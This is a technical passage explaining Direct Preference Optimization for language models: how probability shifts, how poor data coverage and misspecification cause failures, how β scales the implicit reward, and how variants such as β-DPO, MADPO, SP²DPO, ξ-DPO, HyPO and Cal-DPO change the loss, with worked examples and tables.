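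### Where the probability goes

The GPT-2 Medium run showed that the chosen response can become less likely while the loss improves. In theory, its probability can fall almost to zero. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* considers the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. It shows that the loss then approaches its lowest possible value if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses approaches zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore go to texts that no judge has seen.

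The paper illustrates this with a model that picks each word independently of the others. In an invented example with a five-word vocabulary, the chosen response is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad". DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The scores of "the", "film" and "was" don't change, but their probabilities shrink as "good" takes up more of the total.

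| Log-ratio margin, $h$ | "the film was good" | "the film was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.027% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.060% | 0.0011% | 24% |
| 6 | 0.0070% | 0.00002% | 57% |

The chosen response's probability rises a little and then collapses, because three of its four words have become unlikely. The text that gains the most probability consists only of the word that distinguishes the two responses. A margin of 4 is about right for a 60–40 pair at β = 0.1, but when the margin reaches 4, the chosen response has already lost more than 60% of its probability. A drop in the chosen response's likelihood is therefore not in itself a sign of overfitting, although an excessive margin makes the drop larger.

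Real language models predict each word from its context, so they can learn to make "good" more likely only after "the film was". The example still shows how an update can favor texts outside the data. The paper also finds that in this simple model, the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs may therefore leave more distinct pairs undertrained.

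### Poor data coverage

DPO can also shift probability to the wrong response because the data contain no information about that response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this overoptimization and distinguish it from overfitting. The model scores higher on its learned rewards while its true quality falls, because it has moved towards responses for which those rewards are unreliable.

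Huang and colleagues' counterexample has four possible responses, A to D, and a model that can represent only two sets of rewards. In both sets, A has a reward of 0.5 and D has 0. In the correct set, B has a reward of 1 and C has 0, while the other set swaps the rewards of B and C. The reference model rarely produces B or C, so with ten training pairs there is a 12% chance that neither appears in the data. Both sets then fit the labels equally well, and DPO may settle on the wrong one. The table shows DPO's result for β = 0.1, along with the result of their own method, χPO.

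| Response | True reward | Wrongly learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO moves almost all the probability to C, a response no judge compared with any other. A and D, the only responses in the data, both lose probability. More labels on the same pairs would not help, because the two sets of rewards agree about A and D. A larger β would keep the model closer to the reference, but it would also stop the model from learning what the data support. With a more elaborate construction, Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β balances these two effects well. Adding a loss term to keep the reference model's responses probable also fails in this example.

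χPO changes one line of DPO. Let $u$ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO defines the implicit reward as $\beta\log u$, and χPO defines it as

$$\beta\,(u+\log u).$$

For a response that becomes much more likely, $u$ is far larger than $\log u$, so a modest rise in probability accounts for a high reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, DPO's exact solution can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. For χPO, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor. χPO therefore leaves most of the probability with A, even though it has learned the same wrong rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it has to match, while the amount DPO needs depends on how well they cover every policy the model could represent.

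χPO doesn't solve the single-label problem, however. It clips the implicit margin at twice the maximum reward, and the theory takes that maximum to be at least 1. If the model can set a pair's margin freely, one label can still push the implicit margin to 2, where 0.405 would be correct for a 60–40 pair.

### A model that cannot represent the rewards

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited labels that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so it cannot represent some sets of rewards. DPO then finds the closest rewards that the model can represent, and which rewards are closest depends on which pairs appear most often in the data.

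In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and gives the three responses probabilities in the ratio

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1.$$

It starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities and an average reward of 2. Any change that makes A more likely makes B, the best response, less likely.

Now suppose that nearly all the data compare A with C. Judges prefer A, so DPO increases θ. With β = 1, training ends near θ = 1, where A has 67% of the probability, B has 9% and C has 24%. The model now ranks A above B, and its average reward has fallen to 1.85. Every label type occurred at exactly the right rate, so this isn't overfitting. RLHF would have lowered θ, because that raises the average reward. DPO would also have lowered θ if all three pairs had been equally common.

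Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds adjustable offsets to the implicit rewards during training. The offsets are limited to directions that would not change the RLHF solution for small departures from the reference model. In the example, an offset of 1.5 for both A and B would qualify. The model then only has to represent the remaining difference of 1 between A and B, which it can do by lowering θ, so training can fit every comparison and move in the right direction. In their language model experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. The offsets help when the model is too restricted, but they don't make a single label on a near tie any more informative.

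### Which failures are overfitting

A simple test separates these cases: would the problem disappear if every pair in the dataset had unlimited labels?

| Failure | Would more labels on the same pairs fix it? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A near tie gets an excessive margin | Yes | Overfitting |
| The chosen response loses probability | Not in general | The loss fixes only the difference between two responses |
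| A response outside the data gains probability because of a wrong reward | No, judges would have to compare that response | Poor coverage |
| A restricted model reverses a preference | No | The model cannot represent the rewards |
| Preferences violate Bradley–Terry | No | No set of rewards fits them |

The choice of remedy depends on which failure is present. A larger model can help when the existing one is too restricted, but it also makes individual labels easier to memorize. The failures can also occur together, since a model that memorizes near ties may also move probability to texts that no judge has compared.

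## How β sets the scale of the implicit reward

If 60% of judges prefer a response, the best implicit margin is 0.405 whatever the value of β, but β determines how far the model's probabilities must move to produce that margin. β also multiplies every update during training, and these two effects often oppose each other. Many methods for weak preference pairs change β, and their developers disagree about whether a larger value makes an update stronger or weaker.

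### Only the ratio of reward to β matters

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, reward and β appear only in the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, so for any positive number $c$,

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,r}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/c}\right).$$

Multiplying all rewards by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing β by $c$, so the size of a reward matters only relative to β. Suppose a developer runs RLHF with β = 0.1 on scores from 1 to 10, then multiplies the scores by ten and leaves β unchanged. The optimal model is now the one that β = 0.01 would have given on the original scores.

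DPO fixes them through the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of judges prefer the better response. This is a convention. Kruzhilov makes it visible by adding a noise scale $s$ for the judges, so that the preference probability becomes $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/s)$. If λ is the weight on the KL penalty, the optimal model satisfies $r_1-r_2=\lambda h$, and the preference probability is

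$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda h}{s}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

A KL weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same loss as a KL weight of 0.5 with a noise scale of 5, so the two cannot be distinguished using any amount of preference data. β equals the KL weight only if the noise scale is 1, as the original derivation assumes.

With that convention in place, a preference probability of 0.6 asks for the following log-ratio margins:

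| β | Best log-ratio margin, $h$ | Change in the odds of the first response over the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.5 | × 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | × 58 |
| 1 | 0.405 | × 1.5 |

If the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability, a model trained at β = 1 produces the first 1.5 times as often as the second, which matches the judges' 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, the usual setting, it produces the first 58 times as often, so a slight majority becomes a nearly certain choice even with unlimited labels and no overfitting. This follows from the RLHF objective, in which a low β means that a small advantage in reward justifies a large change in behavior. At β = 0.01 the log-ratio margin is 40.5, but for two responses of 400 tokens that is only about 0.1 per token.

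### A multiplier and a threshold

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the log-ratio margin $h$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The β in front multiplies the update, and the β inside the logistic function sets how large the margin must be to count as a confident preference, at which point the update fades. The table gives the size of the slope at the start of training and at a margin of 20.

| | $h=0$ | $h=20$ |
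|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.000023 |

At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the log-ratio margin is five times as large for β = 0.5 as for β = 0.1. At a margin of 20 it is about 500 times smaller, because the implicit reward margin has reached 10 and the predicted preference probability is already close to 1. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 5. People may call a large β "strong" or "conservative" depending on whether they are thinking of margins below or above that point.

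Kruzhilov works out what this does to a whole training run. Suppose that learning effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for the noise in the updates, the falling learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the slope equal to τ gives the margin at which training stalls:

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right), \qquad \beta>2\tau.$$

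If β is below 2τ, the slope is under the tolerance τ from the first step and the model stays at the reference. The stalling margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. In a sweep on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, the model moved furthest at a β near 0.0028, which puts τ near 0.0006. The KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The smallest values of β left the model almost where it began, contrary to the usual reading that a lower β always lets the model move further.

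The sweep used plain stochastic gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient. AdamW, a more common optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels much of the multiplier. Kruzhilov still found the stall under AdamW, but only at very small β, so most developers will never encounter it at the usual value of 0.1.

Choosing β by the lowest loss can mislead developers, because losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable. The DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta h$, so a run with half the β and twice the margin $h$ has the same loss. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and one with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates also differed by about 14 percentage points, after a correction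 for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's.

Dividing the loss by β removes the multiplier. The slope becomes $-\sigma(-\beta h)$, which starts at $-1/2$ for every β, and the best margin stays the same because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. β then sets only the threshold, and the learning rate sets the speed. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this produces better models, and eight paired runs with the learning rate rescaled to match showed no statistically significant difference in benchmark scores.

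### What β can and cannot tune

The choice of β can greatly change DPO's results. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with five values of β. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. The model scored 6.8% before any preference training, so the default of 0.1 gave less than a sixth of the improvement seen at 0.01. A new method that beats DPO at β = 0.1 may therefore not beat DPO with a better choice of β.

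There is no single good setting either. Wu and colleagues, who proposed a method called β-DPO in 2024, varied β separately on data with small and large gaps between the two responses. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce their win rates:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large gaps | 7% | 28% | 31% |

Larger gaps favored a larger β. Fan and colleagues explain this by treating β as a filter. Raising it suppresses the updates from pairs that the model already separates well and strengthens the updates from pairs that it ranks incorrectly. When most pairs have gaps near zero, there is little to filter, and a low β lets them all contribute about equally.

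But changing β cannot add information to a preference label. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested DPO on pairs that were almost bound to carry a weak signal, because both solutions were correct. They took simple arithmetic problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had solved in all eight attempts, and had the same model judge which of its solutions was better. DPO on the best and worst solutions raised first-attempt accuracy on harder problems from 10.63% to 13.56%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct solutions, reached 14.62% without any comparisons.

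On grade-school word problems, Hiss and colleagues also had a 30-billion-parameter model judge the solutions. The small model's rankings had a rank correlation of −0.2 with the larger model's, a slight disagreement. DPO gained 1.5 percentage points from the small model's judgments and 7.7 from the larger model's. β determines how strongly training acts on a label, so it can limit the harm from a bad label but can't correct it.

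### Changing β from batch to batch

β-DPO turns the pattern in the table into a rule. Models train on small batches of pairs, and for each batch the method computes the average log-ratio margin $\bar h$. As Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, sets it out, the batch then gets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\big(1 + m\,(\bar h - h_0)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is a threshold and $m$ is a number between 0 and 1. Batches with large margins train at a higher β, and batches with small margins at a lower one. β-DPO also resamples each batch, so that pairs with margins near $h_0$ are the most likely to stay in and pairs far away on either side tend to drop out.

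Rho objects that a batch usually mixes near ties with clear wins, which all get the same β, and that β can turn negative. With $m=0.5$, this happens to any batch whose average margin falls more than 2 below the threshold. A negative β reverses the loss, so training makes the rejected response more likely. Because $\bar h$ comes from the model in training, the rule also can't distinguish a batch of near ties from one that the model hasn't learned yet.

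LSC-DPO moves β the other way. Qu and colleagues start from the observation that the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ shrinks as margins grow, so that pairs the model has learned stop contributing. Once this factor has fallen to a set level, they adjust β at every step $k$ by

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,(\beta_k \bar h_k - z^*)\big),$$

where η sets the speed of adjustment and $z^*$ is a target for the average implicit margin. If the implicit margin is above target, β falls. With the target of 0.4 that they used in their sensitivity tests, a batch average of $\bar h=20$ would bring β down to 0.02.

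A lower β evens out the weights within a batch. At β = 0.1, a pair with a log-ratio margin of 0 has 28 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 40, but at β = 0.02 it has only 1.6 times the weight. LSC-DPO therefore keeps training on pairs that would by then have little weight in plain DPO, whether they are clear wins or near ties with margins that are already too large. An implicit margin of 0.4 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 60%, but LSC-DPO holds the implicit margin steady by lowering β, so the log-ratio margin can still grow. For a 60–40 pair, the target log-ratio margin rises from 4 at β = 0.1 to 20 at β = 0.02.

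On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Schedules that changed β at a rate fixed in advance reached at most 20.3% on Llama, so the feedback seems to matter. LSC-DPO was still sensitive to the initial β, and its score fell to 15.2% when that value was 0.8. A correction that strengthens the later training signal to make up for a weak early one raised that result to 19.7%.

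In the same comparison, β-DPO scored 16.6% and 16.4%, below plain DPO on both models. In Rho's experiments, however, β-DPO was by far the strongest of the existing methods. The difference may come from the data, because Rho trained on Reddit summaries and Qu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. Raising β with the batch's margin doesn't reliably help across setups.

### Changing β or the weight for each pair

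MADPO, Rho's own method, takes its signal from outside the model in training. A developer first trains a separate reward model on the preference data, then uses its reward gap $g$ for each pair, counted as positive when the reward model agrees with the label. A coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones, and the DPO loss on the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)}.$$

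Suppose the reward gap $g$ is correct and many judges label the pair. A share $\sigma(g)$ of the labels favours the better response, and the weights change those labels' share of the loss to $\sigma(cg)$. The implicit margin that minimises the loss therefore moves from $g$ to $cg$. For a 60–40 pair with $c=4$, it rises from 0.405 to 1.62, and the model learns to predict 84% agreement. Rho intends this, arguing that pairs with small gaps carry the subtle preferences a model most needs to learn.

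When each pair has only one label, as is usual, a weight can't give a memorized pair a finite best margin. Its effect depends instead on whether the reward model ranks the two responses the same way as the label. If the rankings match, the weight can only lie between one half and 2, but if they differ, it can fall almost to zero. For example, $w$ is about 0.0001 when $c=4$ and the reward gap is 3 against the label. When the gap against the label exceeds a threshold, MADPO sets the weight back to 1, because the formula would otherwise give extremely large values. For gaps against the label below that threshold, "amplifying" a pair largely means discarding its label.

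This makes Rho's large gains harder to interpret. With Qwen2.5-7B on Reddit summaries, MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses, with an AI judge comparing each pair of summaries in both orders) was 31 to 35 points against DPO, 65 to 68 against IPO and 2 to 11 against β-DPO. In a separate test against the starting model, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points. Weakening only the large gaps raised it to between 48 and 52, and amplifying only the small ones raised it to between 80 and 83.

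Rho concludes that learning aggressively from small gaps matters most. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the removal of disputed labels, because the amplified range includes both. The threshold for "small" can also be high. In a stress test on reversed labels, Rho set it at a gap of 7, which means 99.9% agreement under Bradley–Terry. Keeping the disputed labels at full weight while amplifying the rest would show how much of the gain comes from near ties.

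SP²DPO replaces the reward model with ratings from language models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, had three models rate each UltraFeedback pair on the size of the difference between the responses and on their confidence that the difference was real, both from 0 to 1. Three versions of the prompt guarded against quirks of wording. The product of size and confidence sets the pair's β:

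$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\times\text{size}\times\text{confidence}.$$

The raters also note the kind of difference, such as a safety failure or a matter of style, but the formula doesn't use this. A near tie gets a β close to 0.03, and an obvious failure gets one close to 0.3. He and colleagues regard the higher β as the stronger update, the reverse of Rho's reading. They are right at the start of training, when the higher β gives a slope ten times as large. Beyond a log-ratio margin of about 10, the lower β gives the larger slope.

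He and colleagues prove that giving each pair its own β is not equivalent to giving it its own weight. A weight scales the slope of the loss by the same factor at every margin, whereas β also changes the margin at which the slope fades. They present this as an advantage, but it looks more like a drawback for near ties. Lowering β slows the update, as lowering the weight would, but it also makes the best margin larger.

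The gains over a tuned DPO baseline were small. He and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared the best version of SP²DPO with the best of three fixed values of β, by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Best fixed β | Random β per pair | SP²DPO, all raters and prompts | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
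| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | not run | not run | 31.23% |

SP²DPO beat the best fixed β on two models, by 1.07 and 0.10 points, and only when the researchers picked the version that scored best on the benchmark itself. The default version, which combines all raters and prompts, never beat the best fixed β. It beat random values of β on all three models where they tried both, so the ratings seem to carry some information. The fixed values were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and Qu and colleagues found much better results below that range, so a lower β might have made the baseline stronger. The practical case for SP²DPO is that a developer can rate a dataset once and skip the search for β on each new model.

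MixDPO has no rating of individual pairs. Imai and colleagues treat β as a random quantity and learn its distribution along with the model, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

They say this automatically gives less weight to ambiguous pairs. At $h=0$, though, the slope is half the average β for every pair, as in DPO, so a near tie and a clear win start out with the same weight. The loss does give less weight to pairs that the model ranks strongly against the label. At a margin of −20, an even mix of β = 0.05 and β = 0.15 gives a slope of 0.052, compared with 0.088 for a fixed β of 0.1. Such pairs may be ambiguous, but they may also be correctly labelled and hard.

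The largest gains came on PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values among about 1,500 annotators. With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate over the starting model rose from 51.1% under DPO to 59.6% when β followed a log-normal distribution and 62.3% when it followed a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the log-normal version raised the win rate by about two points, but the gamma version lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2% on Pythia and from 71.6% to 54.9% on a small Llama model. Imai and colleagues interpret a wide learned distribution as a sign that people's preferences vary in strength. But the loss depends only on the product of β and $h$, so the width is also affected by how far the model has moved.

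### Replacing β or the reference margin

ξ-DPO drops β altogether. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. SimPO has both a β and a target margin to tune, and Fan and colleagues replace the pair with a ratio. If $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the ratio and the loss are

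$$q = \frac{a_c - a_r}{|a_c + a_r|}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - q)\big]^2.$$

Multiplying both scores by any β leaves $q$ unchanged, and $q$ always lies between −1 and 1. For example, averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give $q = 0.2$. The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so the pull on a pair is proportional to how far $q$ falls below ξ and almost zero once $q$ exceeds ξ.

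A developer sets ξ by computing $q$ for every pair before training and taking a high percentile, the 95th for data with small gaps and the 99.9th for data with large ones. Fan and colleagues infer the size of the gaps from the reward model used to build the data, reasoning that a strong reward model can separate responses of similar quality. On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO beat SimPO on all four models, with length-controlled win rates of 47.1% against 43.8%, 33.2% against 30.2%, 57.5% against 55.6%, and 75.4% against 72.4%. When the loss was allowed to pull pairs back after they passed ξ, the 57.5% win rate fell to 21.7%.

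The ratio solves a problem of units, but it doesn't measure preference strength. It depends on how likely the two responses are under the model, and judges may be evenly split over a pair with a large ratio. ξ-DPO pulls every pair towards the same ξ, so among pairs that judges consider nearly tied, it most strengthens the preference where the model initially favored the rejected response.

HyPO deals with those pairs in another way, by changing the reference margin. The log-ratio margin is the trained model's own margin between the responses, $\Delta_\theta$, minus the reference model's, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, point out that when the reference favors the rejected response, DPO's updates fade while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. They call this premature satisfaction. HyPO puts

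$$\Delta_\theta - \max(0,\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

in the place of $h$, which treats an unfavorable reference as neutral. In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the model has reached −1. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12. By HyPO's formula, the weight is 0.73.

Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had an unfavorable reference even with the strongest of three reference models, so HyPO's change affects much of the data. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across general instruction-following benchmarks. But for a near tie, the early fade can be correct. In the earlier 60–40 example, where the rejected response starts 10 ahead, HyPO at β = 0.1 raises the log-ratio margin from the correct 4 to 14. The model then ranks the pair correctly, but the implicit rewards predict 80% agreement instead of 60%.

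### Does a near tie deserve a stronger or a weaker update?

Rho, along with Wu and colleagues, argues that the training signal should be stronger on close comparisons. A model soon learns to tell a good answer from an obvious failure, and more training on such pairs mainly makes it overconfident. It still has to learn to judge the close pairs. This argument gains force as models improve, because two samples from a good model tend to differ only a little. The main evidence for it is the MADPO ablation and the drop in win rates on small-gap data as β rose.

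He and colleagues argue that near ties should get less weight, because their labels are little better than chance and the two responses differ little in reward. A simple calculation supports this. If a model switches from one response to the other because of a single label, its expected gain in reward under Bradley–Terry is the reward gap times the difference between the probabilities that the label is right and wrong. That gain is 2.7 for a gap of 3 and 0.02 for a gap of 0.2. A near tie would need some compensating advantage, such as a small but consistent preference shared with thousands of other pairs, to deserve equal weight, let alone more.

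Part of the dispute is about wording, since "stronger" can refer to the first update or to the final margin. The table compares a 60–40 pair (a near tie) with a 95–5 pair (a clear win), assuming that the reward model agrees with the label. DPO and MADPO use β = 0.1, and MADPO's coefficient is 2 for the near tie and 0.5 for the clear win. For SP²DPO, the table uses the method's lowest and highest β.

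| | Starting slope, 60–40 | Starting slope, 95–5 | Best $h$, 60–40 | Best $h$, 95–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 4.1 | 29.4 |
| MADPO | 0.058 | 0.043 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| SP²DPO | 0.015 | 0.150 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

SP²DPO starts with a much weaker update on the near tie, but its best log-ratio margin for that pair is more than three times DPO's and larger than its own margin for the clear win. It therefore achieves its stated aim only if training stops early. MADPO barely changes the first update. It mainly changes the final margin, and can do so only where many labels, or many similar pairs, average out. Neither method gives the near tie a smaller final margin than DPO does.

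The published results don't settle the rest of the dispute, because Rho used different datasets, models and judges from He and colleagues. Rho's gain is by far the larger, but it may come from ignoring disputed labels, which would support the other side. In the β-DPO experiments, "small gap" describes how similar the responses are, not whether the label is right. If several annotators or a strong judge agree on which of two close responses is better, there is a good case for learning from the pair. If the pair has only one label, from a judge that might reverse its verdict when the responses are swapped, a weaker update is safer. Lowering the pair's weight weakens the update without the larger final margin that a lower β produces.

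## Calibrating the implicit reward to a target value

Changing β or a pair's weight affects how far DPO separates two responses, but the loss still depends only on the difference between their log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives each log-ratio its own target. A finite target could also keep the margin on a near tie from growing too large, if the target reflects how close the pair is.

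### The definition and the loss

Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward scale-calibrated if it equals the true reward in value as well as in order. For every prompt and response in the training data, this requires

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y).$$

Calibration more often means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which is a separate matter. Write $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so that $h=\ell_c-\ell_r$. Dividing the definition by β gives each log-ratio a target of $r/\beta$. Cal-DPO adds the squared distance from each target to a pairwise loss:

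$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\ell_c-\ell_r) + \left(\ell_c-\frac{r_c}{\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\ell_r-\frac{r_r}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the DPO loss without β, which now appears only in the targets. Most preference data have no reward values, so by default Xiao and colleagues set the chosen response's reward to ½ and the rejected one's to −½. The targets are then $+1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$, or +5 and −5 at β = 0.1. The change takes one line of code and adds no settings to tune.

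The worked example from the first section shows what the squared terms do.

| | Start | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Squared term, chosen | 25 | 16 | 100 |
| Squared term, rejected | 25 | 1 | 121 |
| Cal-DPO loss, all terms | 50.7 | 17.0 | 221.0 |

Step B has the lowest DPO loss, but its Cal-DPO loss is far higher than at the start. The term for the chosen response pushes its probability up whenever its log-ratio is below 5, however far the rejected response's probability has fallen. The term for the rejected response stops that probability from falling without limit. Both terms are only penalties, so a chosen response can still lose probability if it shares much of its wording with rejected ones.

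When Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO, as intended. The rejected responses' rewards fell under both methods. Training on Reddit summaries gave the same pattern.

The pairwise term has little effect. At the start of training with β = 0.1, its gradient with respect to each log-ratio has magnitude 0.5, compared with 10 for each squared term. Near the targets, the pairwise gradient shrinks to about 0.00005. Cal-DPO therefore mostly regresses two log-ratios onto two fixed numbers.

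### The missing Z(x)

The exact solution to the RLHF objective gives each log-ratio a different value:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

$\log Z(x)$ cancels in DPO but remains in Cal-DPO, which fits the two responses separately. Cal-DPO's target is therefore correct only if $Z(x)=1$, meaning that $\exp(r/\beta)$ averages 1 over the reference model's responses.

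Suppose a prompt has only two responses, each with a reference probability of ½, and their rewards are ½ and −½. With β = 0.1, the better response has a target log-ratio of 5, which would multiply its probability by 148, to 74. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the log-ratio cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69.

| | Log-ratio, better response | Log-ratio, worse response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
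| Cal-DPO's targets | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Exact RLHF solution | 0.69 | −9.31 | 10 |
| Lowest possible Cal-DPO loss | 0.69 | −5.02 | 5.71 |

Cal-DPO nearly meets the target for the worse response but misses the target for the better one by a wide margin, so it ends with little more than half the correct separation between them. The harm is small here, because the better response still gets 99.7% of the probability instead of 99.995%.

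One reply is that real responses are very different from this case, because a language model gives any particular long text a tiny probability. The chosen response in the worked example starts with a log-probability of −42, and raising it by 5 gives −37, which is still a negligible probability. The model can take the added probability from many other texts. Since the definition covers only responses in the training data, a flexible enough model could satisfy it on every pair.

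This reply works if the model memorizes individual responses. But developers want the model to generalize, so that other good responses also become more likely. A target of 5 requires the model to make a response $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as it is under the reference model. All the responses with that target can therefore have a total reference probability of at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If the developer builds each pair from two samples of the reference model, half of the samples get the label "chosen", and no model can make half of the reference model's output 148 times as likely.

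Omitting $\log Z(x)$ can also give the target the wrong sign. If just 1% of the reference model's output has a reward of 1, then $\log Z(x)$ is at least 5.4. A response with a reward of ½ should then have a log-ratio of −0.4 or lower, but Cal-DPO sets the target at +5. Under the RLHF objective, a chosen response should lose probability when the model can produce a sufficiently better one.

Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from every reward for a prompt would repair the definition without changing the preference probabilities. But a developer would have to estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging over sampled responses, and a few rare responses with high rewards can dominate that average.

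### What the theorems assume

Xiao and colleagues prove their results for a population version of the loss, which averages over every response the reference model can produce and uses each response's true reward. The training loss uses only the two responses in each pair, usually with invented rewards of ±½. Xiao and colleagues get from the first loss to the second by letting β approach zero, which turns the weights on the two responses into 1 and 0 but also sends the default targets to plus and minus infinity.

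The first theorem covers only the pairwise term. In its population form, this term is minimized at the exact RLHF solution, and its updates lower the probability of responses that the trained model overproduces. The squared terms are minimized at the same solution only when $Z(x)=1$.

The second theorem states that β times the population loss is an upper bound on the RLHF loss, apart from a shared constant. Xiao and colleagues infer that Cal-DPO, DPO and RLHF all reach the same optimal policy with enough data and a large enough model. However, the bound can fail even when $Z(x)=1$. Suppose two responses both have a reward of zero and reference probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, and the trained model gives each 50%. The optimal policy is then the reference model. The trained model's KL divergence from it is 2.76, but the supposed upper bound is 1.20.

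The error in the proof is replacing an unweighted sum over responses with an average weighted by reference probability. The rare response has almost no weight in that average, even though the trained model has moved half its probability to it. The theorem therefore does not rule out a shift towards responses that the reference model rarely writes.

### The same targets for near ties and clear wins

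The default target rewards of ½ and −½ give a reward gap of 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 73% of judges prefer the chosen response. At β = 0.1, these defaults set the target log-ratio margin to 10 for every pair, but the correct margin is 4.1 when judges split 60–40 and 29.4 when they split 95–5.

A finite target limits overfitting, as it does in IPO. A single label can push the margin of the 60–40 pair to about 2.5 times its correct value, but no further. If the model averages over many similar pairs, 60% of the labels set a target of +10 and 40% set a target of −10, so the squared loss is lowest at a margin of 2, which is half the correct value. In both cases, the loss does not depend on how close the preference is.

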